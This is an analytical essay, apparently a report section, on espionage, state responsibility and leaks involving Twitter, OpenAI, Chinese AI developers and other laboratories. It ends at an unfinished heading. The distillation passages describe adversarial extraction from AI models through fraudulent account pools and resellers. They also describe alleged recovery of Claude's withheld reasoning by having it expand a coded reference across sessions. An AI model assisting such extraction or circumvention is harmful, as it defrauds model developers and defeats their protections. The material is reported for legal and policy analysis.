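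In January 2015 Binasaker emailed Abouammo a file on the account with the words "as we discussed in london". In February Abouammo used the tool to view the account's phone number and email address, and the same month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. In March Abouammo wrote to him, "Proactive and reactively we will delete evil my brother." Abouammo left for a job at Amazon in May. When another $100,000 arrived in July, with an apology for the delay, he asked, "Need anything from Twitter?" In early 2016 a third payment of $100,000 went to a consulting company he had set up.

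Investigators found no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on users' details. His lawyers argued that looking into complaints from prominent Saudis was his job, that the tool displayed private data whether or not he wanted it, and that he had later done social media consulting for Binasaker. Each argument somewhat weakens one piece of evidence, and the later payments could have been consulting fees. But consulting that began after he left Twitter doesn't explain $100,000 that arrived while he still worked there. An apology for late payment also suggests that the two men had already agreed on the money.

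Abouammo made his situation worse when the FBI questioned him in 2018. He valued the watch at $500 and denied receiving money before he left Twitter. When agents asked for paperwork, he went to fetch an invoice and came back half an hour later. The file's metadata showed that he had created the invoice during that half hour.

The defence also disputed that Binasaker was an official at all. He ran a youth charity and a foundation that UNESCO recognises as a non-governmental organisation. The judge, Edward Chen, let the jury treat anyone with "de facto" authority to act for the government as an official, and found ample evidence that Binasaker had such authority. Binasaker had called himself a foreign official employed by the royal court on a 2015 US visa application, and he travelled with the king to Camp David. This broad test matters in monarchies, where influence often comes from closeness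 to the ruler rather than a post. But, as the defence argued, prosecutors could use it to treat any well-connected person as part of the state.

Coercion came up only indirectly. Abouammo told the FBI that he had left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from contacts in the Saudi government, including Binasaker. This was weak mitigation, given the watch, the money and his offer of further help from Twitter after he had left. The statement instead helped the prosecution. Chen called the testimony about that interview the most convincing proof that Abouammo knew he was dealing with an official. An insider who really had been coerced would face the same problem, since describing the pressure means admitting to the relationship.

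In August 2022 the jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered agent and of five other offences, including money laundering and falsifying the invoice, and acquitted him on five fraud counts. Chen upheld the verdict that December and sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court affirmed the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. Abouammo then went to the Supreme Court over whether San Francisco was the right place to try him for falsifying an invoice he had made in Seattle, not over whether he had been a Saudi agent.

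Ali Alzabarah, an engineer whom Abouammo had introduced to Binasaker, did not stand trial with Abouammo. He began opening the same critic's account a week after meeting Binasaker in Washington in May 2015. Twitter questioned him that December, and he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day. By the time of Chen's order, he was working for Binasaker's foundation.

### The recorder at OpenAI

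Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, a company team that searches for listening devices found a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice, the recorder was concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and its contents were encrypted. The department says OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it around 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

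The conference room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added a camera inside, which filmed him on 5 October going in and checking behind the television. The FBI alleges that around the same day he left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder in another room.

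Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reported the FBI's claim that between 24 and 30 September Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to ask about building, installing and encrypting audio recorders. He also allegedly used a workplace tool to look up where OpenAI's leaders met. If a jury accepts these claims, an innocent explanation for the device would be very hard to find. The claims don't indicate who was going to listen to the recordings.

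The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, the day OpenAI fired him. He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors need to prove that he deliberately used a device to record other people's conversations, or tried to. They don't have to prove a motive, a trade secret or a foreign government's involvement. By mid-October neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence that anything had leaked.

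Prosecutors acknowledge that they don't know the motive. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they wrote that the engineer's conduct was criminal whether he wanted "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to help a foreign government, or both. They added that more serious charges might follow. On 24 October, EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that investigators were considering an economic espionage charge.

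As of early December, prosecutors had brought no such charge, nor one under section 951. On 6 November, Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single count. Later that month his lawyer, David Rizk, asked the court to release him, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk's argument presumed, "without support", that their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report.

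Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's detention on 19 October, but on 24 November he granted release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He was describing the case before him, in which the only charge was interception, and was not ruling on whether Alfozan was a spy.

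### What the alleged Saudi links are worth

The allegations about Saudi Arabia come mainly from arguments over bail, where prosecutors were trying to show that Alfozan would flee. Their value as evidence of spying depends on how often the same facts are true of Saudi engineers abroad who aren't spies. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten Saudi engineers who secretly work for their government have a powerful contact at home offering them a job, and that three in ten of the others do. Learning of such a contact would then triple the odds that an engineer is a spy. Odds of a thousand to one against would become about 333 to one against.

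Prosecutors allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a planned AI initiative. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. He replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), relaying WIRED. The Saudi royal family is very large, and a country trying to build an AI industry would naturally try to hire a citizen who works at OpenAI. Agreeing with a recruiter's flattery also requires little commitment. The exchange is almost no evidence that someone told him to plant a recorder. If anything, a government with a source inside OpenAI would have reason to want him to stay there.

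The job offer matters more as a possible motive. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, two weeks after the recorder was installed. People who move home for a job often fly one way, so the ticket alone proves little. But someone about to join a new AI project could benefit from knowing OpenAI's plans, and this would explain the recorder without any instruction from abroad. Such a motive might still support a charge of attempted economic espionage if the project was under government control and he meant the recordings to benefit it. For a charge under section 951, prosecutors would have to prove that he had agreed to take directions from an official. They would also have to show that the royal, whom they haven't named, had real authority and wasn't just related to people who have it.

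The family's travel looks more suspicious at first. Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country soon after his arrest. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for their original one-way tickets, and that a Saudi military officer rebooked them in business class after the airline cancelled the flight. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the new flight was to Qatar, while CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they left for Saudi Arabia. Both could be right if they stopped in Qatar on the way home.

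Alfozan's lawyers answer that the officer is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to come back to support Alfozan. If the officer is a relative, the rebooking is very weak evidence of spying, since families help in a crisis and some have members in the military. Marriage and birth records should show whether he is. The lawyers' explanation doesn't cover the tickets that the government bought, though a government may well help a woman and her baby when her husband has just been jailed abroad. The purchase would suggest an unusual interest in this family if Saudi Arabia almost never buys tickets for the families of citizens arrested for, say, drink-driving, but not if it usually does.

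The same test applies to the bail money. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover Alfozan's entire bond. *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that Tse asked at the October hearing, "Even if I set it at $10 million?" and said the offer "seems like a blank check". Part of a consulate's job is to help citizens in trouble, but an offer without a limit is unusual. A government might make one to protect its agent, but it might equally want a scarce AI engineer back or wish to avoid the embarrassment of a trial.

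Moon's November report of an alleged affiliation with the Saudi government is harder to weigh, because an affiliation can be anything from a salaried post to occasional advice. Engineers who do well abroad often advise ministries, state funds or universities at home, and doing so openly is not a crime. Advice would be stronger evidence than a job offer if it drew on confidential OpenAI work, if Alfozan hid it from the company, or if the body he advised asked about OpenAI's plans. Unlike shared nationality, a working relationship at least gives officials an occasion to make such requests.

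Together, the links are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Alfozan and his wife come from a well-connected family, which alone could explain the royal contact, the officer and perhaps the consulate's generosity, so these should not be counted as three independent pieces of evidence. The publicly reported evidence also lacks the pattern that led to Abouammo's conviction, in which an official showed interest in particular information and the insider then looked it up and was paid. A message asking what OpenAI's executives were planning, or money that arrived after a recording, would make the case much stronger.

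The links are much better evidence that Alfozan might flee, because rich and powerful friends in a country make it easier to settle there, whatever he was doing with the recorder. The terms of his release partly address that risk. Alfozan is to put up $500,000 himself and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, so if he fled, people he knows would lose a great deal of money, whereas a consulate could absorb the loss. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his contacts with Saudi officials still gave him a reason to flee the US. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

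## When a state is responsible for what companies and hackers take

The jury that convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent made no finding against Saudi Arabia. International law sets the rules for blaming a state, and lawyers usually take them from the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them and commended them to governments, but lawyers treat most of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as binding.

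Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A government accused of theft can therefore argue either that the thief was not acting for it or that the theft broke no international rule.

### Four ways a theft can be a state's act

Suppose an American laboratory stores its best model's weights in a data centre abroad. Someone copies them, and a month later a start-up in that country is selling access to the same model. Whether the country's government is responsible depends on who copied the weights and on that person's connection to the state.

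Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, police forces and armies. If an officer in the army's cyber unit copied the weights, the theft is the state's act, and nobody has to show that a minister ordered it. Under Article 7, it is still the state's act if the officer disobeyed orders, as long as the officer was acting in an official capacity. An officer who broke in from home, on a private laptop, to pay off gambling debts would be acting privately.

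Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison. Suppose the country's law lets a private security firm inspect data centres. If the firm's inspectors copied the weights during an inspection, the state would be responsible. Article 5 would not apply if the firm's sales department hired hackers to get the weights, because selling software is not a governmental function.

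Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A ministry that pays hackers to steal a particular model's weights is clearly responsible. The case is harder if the ministry trains and funds the hackers but lets them choose their own targets. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the US was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels merely because it had financed, armed and trained them. The US would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. By that standard, the ministry that let the hackers choose their targets would not be responsible for the theft. A UN war-crimes tribunal applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups in 1999, but the International Court declined to adopt it in 2007. The strict test rewards governments for not directing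 their hackers closely, though the looser one could make a state responsible for thefts it knew nothing about.

Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice treated the students as private actors when they stormed the embassy, but held that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided that it should continue. If the start-up stole the weights on its own initiative, a minister would have to do something comparable, such as announcing that the state stood behind the operation and would keep the weights. Congratulating the start-up or buying access to its model would not make the state responsible for the theft, though the state would still be responsible for whatever it did with the model.

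A government might be at fault if it knew about the theft and did nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty extends to cyber operations, and the victim's state can rely on it only if the theft infringed that state's rights.

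### Whether peacetime economic spying breaks international law

An act can be attributed to a state without being unlawful. *State responsibility*, a textbook chapter, calls the commission's rules "secondary" because they take effect only when a state breaches a primary obligation. If the army officer copied the weights, the laboratory's government would still have to name the obligation the officer's state had breached.

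It is difficult to show that spying itself breaks international law, because no general treaty bans it in peacetime and most large states do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage doesn't in itself violate international law, though the method might. An intrusion that wrecked a data centre's cooling system could be unlawful even if copying the data was not.

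Lawyers who think economic spying is illegal rely mainly on sovereignty and trade treaties. Russell Buchan, in *Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2018), argues that a state violates another's sovereignty when it enters computers on that state's territory without consent. France broadly accepts that a cyber intrusion can violate sovereignty. The British government has said since 2018 it sees no specific rule against cyber operations that fall short of a prohibited intervention in another state's affairs.

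World Trade Organization rules require members to protect confidential business information against dishonest commercial practices. But David Fidler pointed out in *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law* (2013) that these duties generally apply within a member's own territory, so they are poorly suited to secrets that a government takes from another country. In the invented case, the weights were already on the state's own territory, which strengthens the argument from trade rules and leaves almost no argument from sovereignty.

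The Tallinn experts' view seems to describe current law better, since governments that catch foreign spies usually expel or prosecute them without naming an international rule that the sending state broke. It is less convincing as an account of what the law should be, because a company that loses its main asset to a foreign army has suffered a serious wrong even if no treaty covers the theft.

The US and China addressed part of the problem with a political commitment rather than a treaty. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage. The commitment doesn't mention insiders, so a ministry that recruits an engineer to carry files out of the building doesn't obviously break it.

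The wording permits theft for military or intelligence purposes. This suited the US, whose agencies collect economic information but say they don't steal trade secrets for American companies. The distinction is hard to apply to model weights, because an intelligence agency and a start-up can use the same file.

The promise's effect is uncertain. The security company FireEye found far fewer intrusions by China-based groups in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), but the decline had begun in mid-2014, a year before the promise was announced. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds, which China denied.

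### How investigators attribute an intrusion

All four tests depend on knowing who did what. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intrusion happened. Others work out what sort of attacker could have organised it and what it wanted. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why, and decide how much to tell the public. Rid and Buchanan argue that attribution is a matter of degree, neither solved nor impossible, and that its quality depends on the investigators' skill, time and resources, and on how much a government thinks is at stake.

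Investigators tracing the stolen weights might start with malware, server addresses and the hours at which the intruders worked, but intruders can borrow other groups' tools or plant false clues. The intruders ignored customers' payment details, which suggests that they weren't ordinary criminals. However, any rival company would also have a motive to take the weights. To link the intruders to a ministry, investigators would probably need an intercepted message or a source inside the ministry, and a government will rarely publish such intelligence for fear of losing the source.

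AI has also made unusual sophistication, a traditional sign of state involvement, less useful as a clue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American laboratory that makes the Claude models, describes an activist, several criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic links one campaign against Ukrainian and European targets to Russia because an operator spoke Russian and the methods and targets were "consistent with" Russian state espionage. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they would be weak evidence of the instructions or control that Article 8 requires.

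Making an accusation public is a political decision. It can warn other victims and justify sanctions, but it can also expose sources and upset negotiations. In April 2026 the US State Department ordered its diplomats to publicise alleged theft by Chinese companies from American AI laboratories, partly to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up", according to a cable described by Satter (2026). OpenAI, by contrast, kept quiet about a 2023 breach that it believed was the work of a private individual. The prominence of an accusation is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

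Outsiders usually see the conclusion and some of the technical traces, but they can't examine the intercepts or find out which other suspects the investigators considered. They can still check whether the published dates and details are consistent, and whether companies with separate data reached the same conclusion.

### Pangang and the problem of state-owned companies

Investigators may know which company gained from a theft but disagree on whether the company is part of the state. The abandoned prosecution of the Pangang Group concerned the American company DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. According to the indictment summarised by Sidley, Chinese officials made the process a priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees to steal it. Liew allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with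 Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received a 15-year sentence.

Any one substantial tie to the Chinese government, such as sponsorship, was enough under the espionage statute's definition. The companies argued that if they were that close to the state, they should share its immunity from American courts. But courts have read the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act as protecting a company only if a foreign state directly owns a majority of it. A subsidiary of a state holding company fails that test even if the government ultimately owns every share.

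The Ninth Circuit appeals court held in 2021 that the Pangang companies had not shown that they qualified for immunity. The companies then claimed immunity under older, judge-made law. The court rejected that claim too in 2025, because they had not shown that they performed functions comparable to those of a government agency.

Pangang could therefore be close enough to the state for a theft to count as espionage, but too distant to share the state's immunity. The two laws have different purposes, which explains a result that may look unfair to the defendants. The espionage statute depends on whom a theft benefits, and a government can benefit through a company it owns indirectly. Immunity keeps one country's courts from judging another country's government, and there is less reason to extend it to a company that makes pigment.

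Neither definition settles whether the theft was China's act under international law. The International Law Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about the particular conduct. So the most important allegation against China was that officials had enlisted Liew. If they asked him to obtain stolen technology, the theft could be China's act under Article 8, even if Pangang had been entirely private.

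The trial that might have tested this allegation began only after years of argument over immunity and over whether prosecutors had properly served the companies with summonses. A week into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case "with prejudice", which means they can't bring the charges again, but the immunity rulings still stand. Prosecutors gave no reason, so the dismissal is not much evidence for or against Chinese officials.

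### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions, which doesn't require copying the stronger model's weights. In February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

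By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The US government had added its own accusations on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide users' identities and locations. They call distillation the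 "critical core" of the companies' development work.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused the US of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li added in the state-run Global Times that the agencies had provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In April the Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

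These accusations combine the claims that the companies did it, that it was wrongful, and that the Chinese state was behind it. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

### Whether the companies did it

Some of the distillation is public. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, cites a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Alibaba models. Because the researchers published this experiment, it does not count as a covert campaign.

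Most of the evidence for covert campaigns comes from the American laboratories' own records. Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is hard to explain innocently. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it published only a description of its logs.

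The resellers make mistakes in assigning blame more likely. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool serving Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A Chinese model may therefore have learned from Claude even if its developer never opened a fake account.

The agencies' advisory makes broader claims, some of them careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The dates can't be right as written, though the agencies may have merged several campaigns, since DeepSeek kept updating V3.

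The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model also went further than the published evidence. In July the White House accused Moonshot of building it by copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* said there was a lack of evidence, and Moonshot denied the allegation.

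The agencies repeated the Fable claim in September, but Anthropic's report that month gives it little support. In the report's ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic, the vast majority of requests went to a different model, Opus. The attempts on Fable that the report describes were by Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai.

Several of these companies probably used American models on a large scale without permission, but how much they gained is much less clear. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what went into the models' training.

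### Whether it was wrongful

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing by an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, likewise praised "legitimate" distillation and condemned the "large-scale, covert" kind. Whether a company did wrong therefore depends mainly on how it obtained the outputs.

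The agencies allege breaches of the laboratories' terms of use, which is a matter for a civil lawsuit. Anthropic makes a more serious allegation, that the reseller networks used stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. That would be fraud regardless of how anyone used the models' answers. But the developers who bought access from the resellers are to blame for the fraud only if they knew about it or ignored obvious signs of it.

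Trade-secret theft is harder to establish. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Chinese laboratories were using distillation to extract trade secrets. But an answer that any paying customer can read is hardly secret. Claude's full reasoning is more plausibly a trade secret, because Anthropic withholds it from users. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly recovered this reasoning by taking a coded reference from one session and getting Claude to expand the reference in another. If so, they deliberately got around a protective measure, which is much closer to theft than reading ordinary answers.

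China's Ministry of Commerce says that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models. This is a good reply to anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but a weak one to the allegations of fraud, because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow others to build on them. The agencies also ignored the difference between openly licensed and restricted models when they listed GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, since OpenAI releases that model under a permissive licence.

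The companies may also have wronged their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The requests included working passwords for a Russian government database, and camera footage from a user who was tracking one person in Chengdu and was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

### Whether the Chinese state was behind it

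DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers who were building a system for a Chinese police bureau. A government directing these campaigns would hardly want its police and military material sent to an American company. This is evidence against close state control, but it doesn't rule out looser involvement, because officials may not have known the details.

The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but don't allege that Beijing gave orders. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, "likely" is well below certain, and awareness falls well short of the instructions, direction or control that Article 8 requires. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models. Not every Chinese company distilled them. In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, one of China's largest technology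 companies, banned staff from distilling rivals' models, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026).

Those who blame the state point to its funding and its use of the results. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a November report by two committee chairmen, argues that spreading downloadable models worldwide is a deliberate Chinese strategy backed by state policy and capital. CNAS (2026), from an American think tank, notes that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers. Both points may be true, but funding is the kind of general support that did not make the US responsible for the contras' abuses, and using a product does not amount to adopting the way its maker obtained it.

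China has not adopted the conduct under Article 11 either. Its officials deny that any wrongdoing occurred. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

If Beijing knew of fraud on this scale and let it continue, the US could accuse it of failing to act. The US might also invoke the 2015 commitment, but that covers a government that "knowingly" supports theft. The US would have to show that Beijing supported the fraud rather than merely knew about it, and that distillation through fake accounts is theft.

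Attribution is much easier for the Chinese military's own experiments. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a paper by researchers in Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. They used GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. A military unit is an organ of the state, so under Article 4 the experiment was China's act, whoever approved it. But it is hard to say which international obligation the experiment breached, since the unit used a commercial product on what appears to have been its own code.

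The US can sanction companies without proving that Beijing was behind them, as it did with Ding's start-up.

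## Leaks to rivals and the public, and what laboratories are to blame for

An engineer who takes a laboratory's files to a local competitor can do as much commercial harm as one who takes them abroad. The accuser doesn't have to prove a link to any government, but still has to show what the engineer knew. To blame the competitor too, the accuser also has to show what the competitor did. When files appear on the internet, nobody may ever learn who posted them.

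### Anthony Levandowski and Uber

Levandowski worked from 2009 to 2016 on Google's self-driving-car project, which is now Waymo. While preparing to leave, he downloaded thousands of the project's files to his own laptop. He then founded Otto, a self-driving-truck company that Uber bought later in 2016.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski in 2019 with 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*), he admitted taking an internal update on the project's progress to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that the loss could be as much as $1.5 million. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts but showed the judge evidence of the wider copying. Judge William Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". In August 2020 he sentenced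 Levandowski to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution.

Levandowski never served the prison term. Alsup had postponed it because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021. The pardon gives no reason to doubt his confession.

Uber's share of the blame is less certain. Before completing the Otto purchase, Uber hired investigators, who found that Levandowski still had Google files. It also agreed before then to cover some legal claims that Google might bring against him. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, and they settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, for Uber shares then worth about $245 million. Uber denied that any of Waymo's secrets had reached its technology, and because of the settlement, no jury decided whether they had. Even if Uber was right, it bought Otto after a clear warning, which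 makes it more blameworthy than a company deceived by a new employee.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI sued both the person it accused of taking its files and the alleged recipient. In August 2025 it accused Xuechen Li, an engineer who planned to join OpenAI, of copying confidential files about its chatbot, Grok. xAI won an early temporary order against him, but such an order only preserves the situation until a court can examine the facts. Konduparty (2026) reported in June that Li denied wrongdoing. The case had produced no verdict by then.

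A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees and encouraged them to bring secrets, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and that it instead pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

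xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed that version too on 15 June, this time without leave to try again. Part of the argument concerned a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin held that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed trade secrets in it or that OpenAI had induced him to take any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She also held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

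At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. She left open whether Li took anything. Li could still lose his own case, but that would not make OpenAI more to blame.

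The standard for blaming a recipient is rightly demanding. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and that freedom would mean little if every hire from a rival exposed the new employer to a lawsuit. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator quoted by her firm, Beck Reed Riden, said that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own. The owner must show that the rival received the secrets and used them.

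A drawback of this rule is that a careful recipient can be hard to catch. In the same interview, a recruiter might ask a candidate to describe a difficult problem they solved, which is a way to judge the candidate, and then ask for the exact mix of data in a rival's latest training run, which is a request for a secret. Unless someone wrote down the questions, the rival's lawyers would have only the candidate's memory to rely on.

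### Model weights released to the public

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and began sending the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by then thousands of people had them, and within days programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops.

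Meta has never publicly named the person who leaked the files. The obvious suspect is an approved researcher, though one might have shared the files with a colleague who then posted them. Nobody can say much about the leaker's culpability without knowing who it was. Someone who thought powerful models should be available to all would have had a better reason for breaking the licence than someone showing off, but neither would have had the right to release the files.

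The harm to Meta is also doubtful. In July 2023 the company released a better model, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. An internal Google memo that leaked in May 2023 called Meta "the one clear winner" because outside programmers were improving its model for free. The risk to the public is a separate matter, since nobody can recall weights or stop people from removing the safeguards.

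In a June 2023 letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put much of the blame on the company, arguing that it should have expected the model to spread. They had a point, because Meta had given complete copies to many outsiders and had little control over what happened next. Meta could have let researchers query the model on its own servers, but this would have ruled out much of the research that requires looking inside a model. It took a foreseeable risk for a real benefit, which is less blameworthy than carelessness.

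A later leak from the French laboratory Mistral is better documented. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and users noticed that its answers were much like those of Mistral's unreleased models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He didn't demand that the model be removed, and joked that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

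Mensch attributed the leak to an insider at a customer, and a laboratory's own background checks don't cover its customers' staff. The watermark may have helped to trace the copy, though he didn't say so. He could joke about the leak because the model was old, but a laboratory whose newest weights leaked the same way would probably go to court within a week.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

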